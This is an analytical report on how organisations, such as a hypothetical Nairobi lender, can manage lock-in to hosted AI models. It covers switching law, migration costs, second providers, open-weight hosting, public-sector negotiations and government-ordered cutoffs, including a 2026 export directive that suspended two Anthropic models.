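*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October the two companies had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds, and it plans another review in spring 2027. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would also give Microsoft's business software strategic market status, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. In June, the European Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should face stricter rules as "gatekeepers" (Retail Gazette, *EU targets Amazon and Microsoft cloud dominance in 'Big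 Tech' crackdown*, 2026).

These concessions mostly went to customers whose regulators had asked for them. AWS told the CMA that it had dropped switching fees worldwide, but its new contract terms are for UK customers. According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, IBM planned to charge EU customers only its costs when they switched, but did not extend this to UK customers. A Nairobi lender may benefit from AWS's worldwide policy, but without a matching clause in its contract, it has little protection if AWS reverses the policy. This fits the view that weak buyers get firm rights mainly through public law.

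### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*, 2023) gives customers a right to switch between "data processing services". It has applied since September 2025 and covers all sectors, whereas DORA requires exit plans only from financial firms.

Suppose a hospital in Valletta tells its provider on 1 March that it wants to leave. The provider can require at most two months' notice, so the move begins by 1 May. During a transition of up to 30 days, the provider must continue the service and give reasonable help, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. The hospital then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. If the notice and transition periods both ran to their limits, the service would continue until 31 May and the hospital could retrieve its data until at least 30 June.

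The transition can last up to seven months in exceptional cases, according to Deloitte Legal. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the customer can also ask for more time. Under Anthropic's standard terms, by contrast, access stops when the contract ends.

Providers may charge no more than their costs for a switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. They may still impose "proportionate" penalties for ending a contract early, so a customer that has promised a minimum spend could still face a large bill. They may also keep charging customers, at cost, for regularly moving data between two clouds.

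The switching right applies to contracts with EU customers, according to DLA Piper (2025), but not to services built mainly for one customer or supplied for a short test. The Nairobi lender can't use it because it isn't an EU customer. The Valletta hospital might get the transition period it would otherwise have to negotiate, but only if the Act covers hosted models.

It is uncertain whether access to a hosted AI model counts as a data processing service. Bundesnetzagentur's *data processing service*, a German regulator's explanation of the term, includes finished software that customers use over the internet but excludes services where the customer uses only a function that data processing makes possible, such as video streaming. A provider could argue that a customer who sends a payslip and receives a salary figure is using only such a function. The customer could reply that it is renting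 computing power on demand, and perhaps storing documents and training its own version of the model on the provider's systems. The customer's argument seems stronger for Bedrock and Foundry, which are part of general cloud platforms, than for a bare API that stores nothing.

Even if the Act applies, the provider can withhold data about the internal workings of its service, very probably including the weights and filters, to protect trade secrets. The switching process also starts with a request from the customer, so the Act helps little when a provider withdraws a model or its home state forbids the service. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, so a customer should check the wording in force when it leaves. *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks up the proposed changes clause by clause.

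### What moves and what has to be rebuilt

If the Nairobi lender decides to replace Claude with another company's model, it first has to find every program that uses Claude, including small scripts that nobody has looked at for a year. It then copies its instructions, documents, test questions and logs. A million payslips and their instructions, at 1,500 tokens each, come to about 6 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a memory stick. Free egress would therefore save this lender almost nothing, although a firm with large archives of scanned images would save more.

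| What the lender has | What it can take | What it has to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full text | Wording that suited the old model |
| Fine-tuned version | The training examples | The version itself |
| Retrieval index | The original documents | The index, unless it keeps the same embedding model |
| Test set | Questions, correct answers and past results | Results for the new model |
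| Approvals | Old assessments, as a starting point | A new contract and new assessments |
| Staff routines | Manuals | Experience of the new model's mistakes |

The instructions are easy to copy, but they may not work as well with a new model. A line that stopped the old model from guessing missing figures might make the new one reject every blurred payslip.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on the customer's own examples. The lender can take those examples when it leaves, but usually not the fine-tuned model, because that consists of changes to the provider's secret weights. Even if the lender could take the changes, they would be useless with a different model.

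A retrieval index lets an assistant look up passages in an organisation's documents before it answers. A separate program, the embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the index finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Different embedding models produce incompatible numbers, so a customer that loses access to its old model has to process all its documents again with a new one. This reprocessing needs little supervision.

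The lender then runs its test questions on the new model, corrects the instructions and tests again. At a bank, approval may take longer than the technical work, because the bank has to negotiate the new contract and, under DORA, may have to notify its supervisor. Finally, the lender runs both models side by side, moves its traffic across in stages and asks the old provider to delete the lender's data.

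### What a move might cost

Cloud switching periods give some idea of how long a large move takes. The CMA's papers explain the extension to 180 days as extra time for complex migrations, and EU law allows a seven-month transition, so half a year is plausible for a big customer. A small lender replacing only a model should need less time.

The estimate below uses invented figures, with staff time at $25 an hour. The marking time uses the earlier estimate of two minutes per answer.

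| Task | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting the data | 6 gigabytes | About $0 |
| Rewriting instructions and software | 160 hours | $4,000 |
| Marking five rounds of 880 answers | 147 hours | $3,700 |
| Training 40 staff for three hours each | 120 hours | $3,000 |
| Outside legal and security review | One review | $6,000 |
| Paying for a second model during the overlap | One month | $5,000 |
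| Total | | $21,700 |

The total is a little over a third of the $60,000 the lender pays for its model each year. If a program could mark the answers, the cost would fall by almost $3,700. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work "at least to a degree", but they won't shorten a supervisor's review.

Staying with the same provider also costs money, because the lender has to adjust its instructions and test the replacement each time Anthropic retires a model, roughly once a year. If that costs the same $7,700 as in the table, leaving costs only about $14,000 more than staying. A rival whose model was a quarter cheaper would save the lender $15,000 a year, which would cover that difference within a year. So the best time to compare rivals is when Anthropic is about to retire a model.

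### A second provider

A customer can prepare for a sudden exit by keeping a second model ready. Few cloud customers keep a second version of their whole system ready with another provider. Jigsaw found no firm that had simply duplicated its systems on two clouds, although some kept recovery plans or used open-source tools that would be easier to move. One retailer had a single infrastructure manager for Azure and no budget to hire another for AWS.

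A second model is much easier to maintain than a second cloud, because both models can accept the same questions. The lender could send 5 percent of its requests to the second model and run its monthly test on both. The extra test would cost little, apart from any time staff spend marking the answers. The lender should also check that the second provider will accept its full traffic at short notice, since other customers may switch to that provider on the same day.

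If both models run on Bedrock, the lender can switch between them quickly, but it loses both if AWS suspends its account. Buying the second model through another cloud, or directly from its maker, avoids this. If both providers are American, a single US government order could still stop both.

A simple calculation shows how much the home state matters. Let a be the yearly chance that a provider stops serving the lender for its own reasons, and g the chance that its home state orders all its providers to stop. If the two providers' own failures are independent, the chance of losing both in a year is

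g + (1 − g) × a²

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lender has a 2 percent chance of losing a provider's service for reasons specific to that provider, and a 1 percent chance of losing it because the provider's home government orders a cutoff. A lender with one provider then has about a 3 percent chance of losing service. Adding a second provider from the same country reduces this only to about 1 percent, because a government order would affect both. If the second provider comes from another country with the same risks, and the two governments act independently, the chance falls to about 0.09 percent.

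The US and Chinese governments may well not act independently of each other. In a serious dispute, either could threaten to cut off customers that use the other country's models. Some customers will also be unwilling or unable to send personal data to a Chinese provider.

European models are another option. The French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). A customer that prefers a hosted European model should ask whose cloud the model runs on, because a US cloud would leave the customer exposed to US orders.

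### An open-weight model on local machines

A customer that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them even if the developer or its government later objects, although it may stop receiving updates. Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

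Ergo fails on 20 more tasks in every 100 than Opus. If Opus costs $1 a task and Ergo 10 cents, using Ergo for 100 tasks saves $90, so it is the better choice for everyday use if a person can repair each extra failure for less than $4.50. As a fallback, Ergo may be worth using even if repairs cost more, because the alternative may be no model at all. But a coding test is weak evidence of how well a model reads payslips or answers in Swahili, so the lender would have to run its own tests.

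The hardware has to hold the whole model in memory. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight AI chips of 141 gigabytes each has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves a little room for the text the model is processing. A small country that wanted a shared national service would need at least two such servers, so that one could take over if the other broke down. The prices below are assumed round numbers, and chip prices can change quickly.

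| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers | $400,000 each, used for four years | $200,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | 30 kilowatts at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | $53,000 |
| Four engineers | $50,000 each | $200,000 |
| Premises, network and spare parts | | $50,000 |
| Total | | $503,000 |

This is more than eight times what the Nairobi lender pays for Claude, so the lender could not justify it alone. Twenty lenders could share it for about $25,000 each, and a government could also open it to hospitals and ministries. Two servers might not handle every request at the busiest hour, so the operator would have to decide in advance whose requests came first.

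Many tasks don't need one that large. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 30 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on a single chip of this kind. If it reads payslips well enough, the lender could keep processing applications during an outage and have staff answer borrowers' questions.

Local machines don't remove every foreign dependency. The most capable AI chips are mostly American designs, so the US government could restrict replacements or new purchases. Servers already running would keep working, which would at least give the country time to find another solution.

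### Escrow of weights

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral company holds a copy of a supplier's software and gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting it. Banks have long used these arrangements for ordinary software. A frontier model provider has much more reason to refuse one than an ordinary software supplier does, because the model's weights are its most valuable secret and every extra copy increases the risk of theft.

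A customer that received the weights would still need the servers and engineers described above, as well as the provider's software for running the model. Escrow would also probably fail after a government order, because an escrow company in the United States would have to obey the order too, and sending a copy of the weights abroad beforehand might need the government's permission.

There is no well-known case of a frontier provider placing weights in escrow for an ordinary customer. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models comes closest, but Anthropic keeps them itself and has not promised to hand them over. With an open-weight model, the customer can download a copy in advance and check from time to time that it still runs.

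## What public buyers have obtained by negotiation and complaint

Most customers will keep renting foreign models because few can afford to run their own, so they need to know how far a determined buyer can change a supplier's terms. Governments should have the best chance, since they buy in bulk, employ lawyers and can publish what they find. The best-documented European cases concern office software and cloud services, but the suppliers involved, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, also sell AI models.

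### The European Commission and Microsoft 365

The European Commission uses Microsoft 365 and leads the buying of Microsoft products for the other EU institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law against those institutions, examined an earlier Microsoft contract in 2019 and sent the institutions recommendations in March 2020. The Commission signed a new contract on 7 May 2021. Five days later the EDPS opened a formal investigation because several of its most serious concerns appeared unresolved.

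In its March 2024 decision, the EDPS (2024) welcomed the new contract's detailed audit provisions. It still found that the Commission had not worked out which personal data went to which recipients in which countries. The Commission thus had a right to inspect Microsoft's processing, but its contract did not state clearly enough what Microsoft was allowed to do, which limited the breaches an audit could find.

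The EDPS reprimanded the Commission and gave it nine months, until 9 December 2024, to map the transfers and correct the contract. By then the Commission also had to stop data flowing to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision, an EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough. The EU had adopted such a decision for the United States in 2023, so the order did not ban transfers there outright.

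These orders bound the Commission, but Microsoft had good reason to help, since it could lose a customer that could not lawfully use its product. Bank regulators put pressure on suppliers in the same indirect way. Microsoft also cared about its reputation, and its Irish subsidiary had objected that findings based on the 2021 facts would "needlessly harm the reputation and business of Microsoft". According to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*, both the Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court while the Commission worked on complying with it.

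The supervisor closed the case in July 2025 and explained his reasons to the Commission in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025).

| Subject | Finding in March 2024 | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The contract did not make clear which data Microsoft could collect, or why | The Commission has specified both, and has measures to keep this so if Microsoft changes how the service works |
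| Transfers | The Commission had no map of who received data abroad | The contract limits transfers to listed countries, and Microsoft is moving more staff and data centres to the EU |
| Requests from foreign authorities | Foreign law could stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a request for data held in Europe | Only EU or member state law may stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about such a request |

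Microsoft may still exceptionally send data to some listed countries that have no adequacy decision, for important reasons of public interest.

The formal investigation and its follow-up took four years and two months. A dispute that long would outlast several of Anthropic's models. The case also concerned only personal data. An AI customer could copy the idea of keeping the contract accurate when the service changes, but would have to extend it to cover the quality of the model's answers.

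### How the Dutch government negotiates

The Dutch central government has a permanent office, SLM Rijk, that deals with its largest technology suppliers. According to Digital Government's *SLM Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and EU CSPs*, the office has set government-wide terms since 2014, at first with Microsoft and later also with Google Cloud, AWS and European companies.

SLM Rijk commissions an independent data protection impact assessment, which studies how a service could harm the people whose data it handles. It then negotiates with the supplier over the serious risks and publishes the results. Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the AWS study, reports in *New DPIA and DTIA on AWS for the Dutch government* that AWS took contractual and organisational measures against seven high risks after these negotiations. Google Cloud obtained a similar result in July 2026, according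 to *Dutch review clears Google Cloud for public sector use* (Tarre, 2026). Both results depend on government bodies following the recommended precautions.

SLM Rijk also has suppliers audited. It reported in a letter to Dutch public bodies that an external auditor had found all the relevant controls in place at Microsoft.

Publication gives the office part of its leverage. A supplier that leaves a serious risk in place can expect every ministry to read about it, and buyers abroad can read about it too. Published reports can also help a much larger buyer build a case. The EDPS used reports from the Dutch Ministry of Justice in its Microsoft 365 investigation because they covered similar products and contracts.

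In April 2026 the Dutch government signed its first such deal with a European cloud company, Germany's STACKIT. The deal gives the government audit rights and lets it end contracts if STACKIT comes under non-European ownership, according to Dutch News' *Government turns to German cloud provider to cut US reliance* (2026). The right to end contracts is valuable because a change of owner could change which government can give the supplier orders, but it would help little with a supplier that is already American.

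Smaller public bodies benefit less. According to Digital Government, SLM Rijk's clients are the ministries, which sit on its customer council. A municipality can read the published assessments for free, but this access does not make it a party to the negotiated contract, so it should ask whether the terms cover it. It also usually has to assess its own use of the service. If it buys through a reseller or software company, that supplier may not have adopted the government's terms.

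A central office can negotiate good terms, but it can't make each ministry plan for a service failure. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) found no risk assessment for 84 of the 126 public cloud services that mattered most to central government. More than half of those services came from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### US law and data held in Europe

No European buyer could negotiate away the US government's authority over US companies. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate, describes two US laws that worry European governments. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a judge's warrant can demand data that a US cloud company controls, wherever the company stores it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets them collect foreigners' data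 from such companies without a warrant. Moving to a Chinese provider would not solve the problem, because China's intelligence law also obliges companies to cooperate at home and abroad.

In its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, the EU's highest court ruled that organisations sending personal data abroad under standard contract clauses must check whether the destination country's law undermines those clauses. If it does, they must add extra protection or stop the transfers. The EDPS applied this ruling to the Commission and found that its transfers to the United States before the 2023 adequacy decision lacked effective extra protection.

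A customer can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key. This works badly for prompts, because a hosted model normally has to process them in readable form. The Cape Town bank could encrypt its archive of card disputes, but it would have to decrypt each case before asking Claude about it.

On 10 June 2025, French senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without France's agreement. He could not, PPC Land reported. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the question concerned data that Microsoft holds through UGAP, which buys for schools and town halls. Buying through UGAP gave these small customers access to a common contract, but it could not remove the US government's power over Microsoft.

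One month later the EDPS concluded that the Commission had ensured that Microsoft would disclose the Commission's European-held data only when European law required it. This is compatible with Carniaux's answer because the EDPS was judging whether the Commission had met its legal duties, through its contract and other safeguards, while Carniaux was asked what could happen if a valid US order arrived. If Microsoft obeyed such an order against the Commission's instructions, the Commission would have a claim for breach of contract, but the US government would already have the data.

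### The suppliers' reply

Microsoft, Google and AWS answered these worries under oath before a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, stressed that the CLOUD Act does not allow bulk access (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). A judge must find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a serious crime. She also testified that Microsoft had never given foreign authorities a French public-sector customer's data, and that its contracts commit it to challenging every request in court.

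AWS's representative testified that no request, including secret requests, had led the company to give the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google's representative gave less assurance about requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). US rules prevent Google from giving details, so it publishes figures only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

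AWS called cyberattacks by far the most urgent danger, and a town hall with one IT employee is probably more likely to lose its records to criminals than to a US court. But customers have to take most of what suppliers say about these risks on trust, because the law can forbid a supplier to disclose a request for data.

All three companies also have products meant to reduce European customers' dependence on the United States.

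| Offer | Who runs it | What the US company does | A remaining limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleu | A French company created by Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft supplies the technology, but has no shares or operational control | The service is built on Microsoft's technology |
| S3NS | Thales, a French defence company | Google supplies technology and has an observer without a vote | Its French security certificate does not cover finished software such as office suites |
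| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS, with European staff | AWS supplies and operates the service | The parent company is American |

AWS says its version could keep working even if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. That would help with a technical break, but US authorities could still put pressure on the parent company. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* makes the broader point that US law can override the measures US cloud companies take. French ownership gives better protection against a demand for data than against the US company becoming unable to supply updates.

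A customer also has to check which AI models these clouds offer. Microsoft and Google both sell installations that run AI without an outside connection. A closed frontier model could run in such an installation only if its developer allowed the weights to run on machines the developer does not control.

French ownership and certification also take time and money. S3NS took five years to produce a working service. Richard cites French auditors who found that certified services cost 25 to 40 percent more than uncertified ones from the same supplier. A hospital that now pays €100,000 a year for an uncertified service might pay up to €140,000 for a certified one.

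In December 2025 Richard's committee amended a bill that would have required such protection for all public data in the cloud. The committee limited the requirement to sensitive data, delayed it until 2030 and exempted municipalities with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants. The French cybersecurity agency thought foreign governments were less likely to want small towns' data. Many of these towns also have no professional buyer, so the exemption is sensible, but it leaves them with only the terms they can negotiate themselves.

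### What the US government asked for

The United States is the home state of most frontier providers and also a very large customer. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, published a draft contract clause for AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) included much of what a worried bank might want:

- When a contractor replaces a model, it makes reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one alongside the old for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version.
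- The contractor reports a change that makes answers materially worse or more biased within seven days of identifying it.
- It gives 30 days' notice before adding another company to the chain that provides the AI.
- It reports security incidents within 72 hours and then sends daily updates.
- The government can run its own automated tests on the live system at any time, and can keep the questions secret.
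- The system shows which model handled a request, and why.
- The government can export its data, including past conversations, in open formats.

The testing right would remove doubt about whether a provider's standard terms allow benchmarking. Routing records would help show whether a cheaper model had answered some requests. Even this draft did not require advance warning of every change, and it relied on the supplier to notice a decline, as OpenAI's email clause does.

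The draft also gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred foreign AI components. After industry objected, the GSA published a softer version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June version limited the licence to the purposes of each contract and protected source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure. It also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for models from companies under US control. The GSA asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with the risk that foreign owners might secretly change a model and so affect government decisions, a risk that also worries other countries using American models.

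Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the GSA issued the final clause on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. The clause took about seven months, and the GSA gave up some of its demands. It applies to US federal contracts, so a ministry in Nairobi can copy the wording but can't rely on it.

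Federal buyers also face the reseller problem. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, even though it used the model under click-through terms it could not negotiate. The June version addressed this with separate clauses for the model's developer, the company that hosts it and others in the chain, but a small contractor would still have to persuade the developer to accept them.

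### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense pushed harder but did not get the terms it wanted. It reportedly demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic refused because it feared the military might use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026 the government designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology.

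Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in California ruled that the company's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but not to punish Anthropic by telling military contractors to end unrelated business with the company.

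On 25 September an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different rule. It decided two to one that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic disagreed and was considering an appeal.

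Seven months of pressure from one of the world's largest buyers had therefore led to a departure and two lawsuits, but no agreement on use. The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's terms because it could turn to other AI companies, an option a small ministry seldom has. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had many other customers.

The appeals court's majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised. A lender in Nairobi has the same basic problem, but it can't bring a whole government into the dispute.

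### Agreements with Australia and Rwanda

Governments outside the United States and China also sign broad partnership agreements with AI companies. The Australian Government (2026) published in full its memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, signed on 1 April. The memorandum covers safety research, economic data, energy, training and the use of AI in public services. It contains no audit, notification or exit right and states that it is not intended to have legal effect.

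The memorandum may still help Australia, because Anthropic intends to exchange technical information with the country's AI Safety Institute, which could learn things about new models that an ordinary customer would not. But if Anthropic stopped sharing, Australia would have no claim against it. A ministry that builds a service on Claude would need a separate contract, which the memorandum allows. Australia's case shows that a rich country with its own safety institute can still enter a partnership that gives it no enforceable rights.

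In February 2026, Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic covering health, education and government services. Anthropic says this is its first agreement of this breadth with an African government. The announcement from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, describes a framework for technical support, training and the use of AI in line with national priorities. These announcements are summaries, so they can't establish whether the memorandum gives Rwanda any right to audit, notification or help with exit.

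Rwanda has somewhat more leverage than its spending would suggest, because a provider that wants more African governments as customers has a reason to make its first big partnership on the continent succeed. The best time to use this leverage is before hospitals and schools depend on the model. The health ministry could ask for 60 days' notice of changes, permission to run and publish its own tests in Kinyarwanda, and continued service for six months after the agreement ends, none of which requires Anthropic to reveal its weights.

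### Buying together across borders

Several small countries could also negotiate as one customer. The EU institutions already negotiate jointly with Microsoft, with the Commission leading the purchasing for all of them. A regional body such as the East African Community could do the same for its members' ministries, much as banks share the work of a pooled audit.

The earlier formula for when a provider accepts a country's clauses shows why this might work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider earns $25,000 a year from each public buyer after paying for the special clauses, and spends $200,000 a year dealing with one country's rules. A country with five buyers brings in $125,000, so the provider would refuse its terms. Three such countries with identical terms bring in $375,000, and the provider deals with only one set of rules. The gain disappears if each country insists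 on its own additions.

The members would also need to write the contract so that hospitals and town halls can use it directly, including when they buy through a reseller. If the members can't agree on a joint contract, one country could still follow the Dutch example by assessing a model and publishing the results, which its neighbours could use in their own negotiations. This would cost the neighbours very little and wouldn't require every government to choose the same provider.

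## Cases in which service was cut off

Even a contract negotiated by a whole region would leave its members exposed if a government ordered the supplier to stop service. Suppliers have cut off customers because of such orders several times since 2022. In three of the best-known cases, the customer lost email, files or other ordinary software. A fourth case is the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. The same questions apply to each case: who gave the order, how much warning the customer had, what the contract allowed, whether a court or regulator helped, and how long the service stayed off.

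### A bank, a refiner and a prosecutor

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch bank owned by Russia's Alfa-Bank. On 6 April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States sanctioned both banks, barring American companies from dealing with them. Suppliers and partner banks stopped working with the Amsterdam bank, and it lost access to email and files it kept with American cloud companies. A Dutch court declared it bankrupt on 22 April.

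The trustees who took over needed the bank's records to collect its loans and pay its creditors. In May the US Treasury issued a temporary licence for transactions needed to wind the bank down, which allowed American suppliers to deal lawfully with the trustees. The suppliers needed this permission even though the bank, the trustees and the court were all Dutch. A bank that kept a recent copy of its records outside its supplier's systems would not have to wait for such a licence.

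Russia's Rosneft owns about 49 percent of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara complained that it had received no notice, had fully paid for its licences, and had broken no American or Indian law. It sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the suspension was lawful.

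Nayara's case shows that sanctions from outside a supplier's home state can also interrupt service. A supplier with staff and subsidiaries in Europe has good reason to follow European law even when it serves a customer in India. Nayara lost its service because of who owned its shares, not because of how it used the software. It could at least sue at home, where Microsoft has a large business to protect. A company in Malawi would have less hope of such a quick result.

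The third case concerns the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider, and many readers concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court.

Microsoft disputed that, saying it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. In both versions, Khan's account was disconnected, but neither makes clear whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision. The court later chose to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package.

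### The directive of 12 June 2026

Each of those sanctions named a person or a company. The order to Anthropic covered almost everyone in the world who was not American.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was for invited organisations that defend computer systems against attack, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, signed a letter to the company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model, including to any foreign person, such as a foreign employee of Anthropic in the United States, but did not formally ban anything.

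The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. One legal ground in the letter was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* says officials were reportedly already worried that organisations with links to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that other public models could do everything described in the report that prompted the order. Mayer Brown doubts parts of the legal case but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government's fear a factual basis.

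Nationality mattered even inside the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's own country. To keep the models running, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used them, according to Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. The rule does not apply to lawful US residents, but it does cover companies incorporated abroad, so it would have barred the Nairobi lender as a foreign company and its staff as foreign nationals.

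The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, after midnight in Nairobi. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported that a customer that later sued alleged Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day, including Americans the order did not cover.

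The government may have tried to get Fable withdrawn before it issued the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Anthropic's customers had no warning, even if the company had some privately.

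### What customers heard and what still worked

Anthropic announced the shutdown on its website, apologised for the disruption and called the order a misunderstanding. It gave no date for restoring access. Vercel, a reseller whose AI Gateway passes requests to many companies' models, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return.

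All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which already received some of the requests blocked on Fable 5. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most customers still had instructions and tests that worked with an older model. The cut-off was therefore much less disruptive than it would have been a year later, when thousands of services might have depended on Fable 5.

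Suppose the Nairobi lender had moved to Fable 5 on the first day and needed three days to return to Opus 4.8. At the daily rate of loss in the earlier example, it would have lost about $26,000, not counting the cost of a substitute. A lender that had kept its old setup ready might have lost a few hours of service.

Some customers may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that software can adopt the newest model automatically or reach it through a sales or programming tool bought from another company. The law firm advised companies to check model names, aliases and fallback settings, and to record when access stopped and which model replaced it. It added that a replacement may need its own review. A bank whose supervisor had approved one model could therefore be barred from using a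 working substitute.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order relied on an unusual reading of the law. The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters requiring a licence, typically for sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that this practice is familiar but that the breadth of this letter is unprecedented.

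Lawyers first doubted that remote use of a model counted as an export, since a customer in Nairobi never receives the model's weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

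Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation hardly turns a chatbot's answers into controlled technology. In distillation, a rival laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the government its best argument that access may give away the technology. But the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed export rule, even though a patient engineer can similarly work backwards from it to the source code.

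A second theory, which the essay credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some of the answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. The letter did not make that argument; it restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled item that they would help someone build.

The letter's scope was also hard to reconcile with the rule it cited. That rule deals with military intelligence in a defined group of countries, but the order applied equally to civilian users elsewhere, such as a clinic in Malawi.

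These objections are strong, but they would have given customers little protection in June, because an order can stop a service for weeks even if a court might eventually strike it down. No court ruled on the objections, and the main one would largely disappear if Congress passed the bill.

### How the order ended

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of suing it over the order. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, met Lutnick and other officials. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reported that dozens of cybersecurity specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

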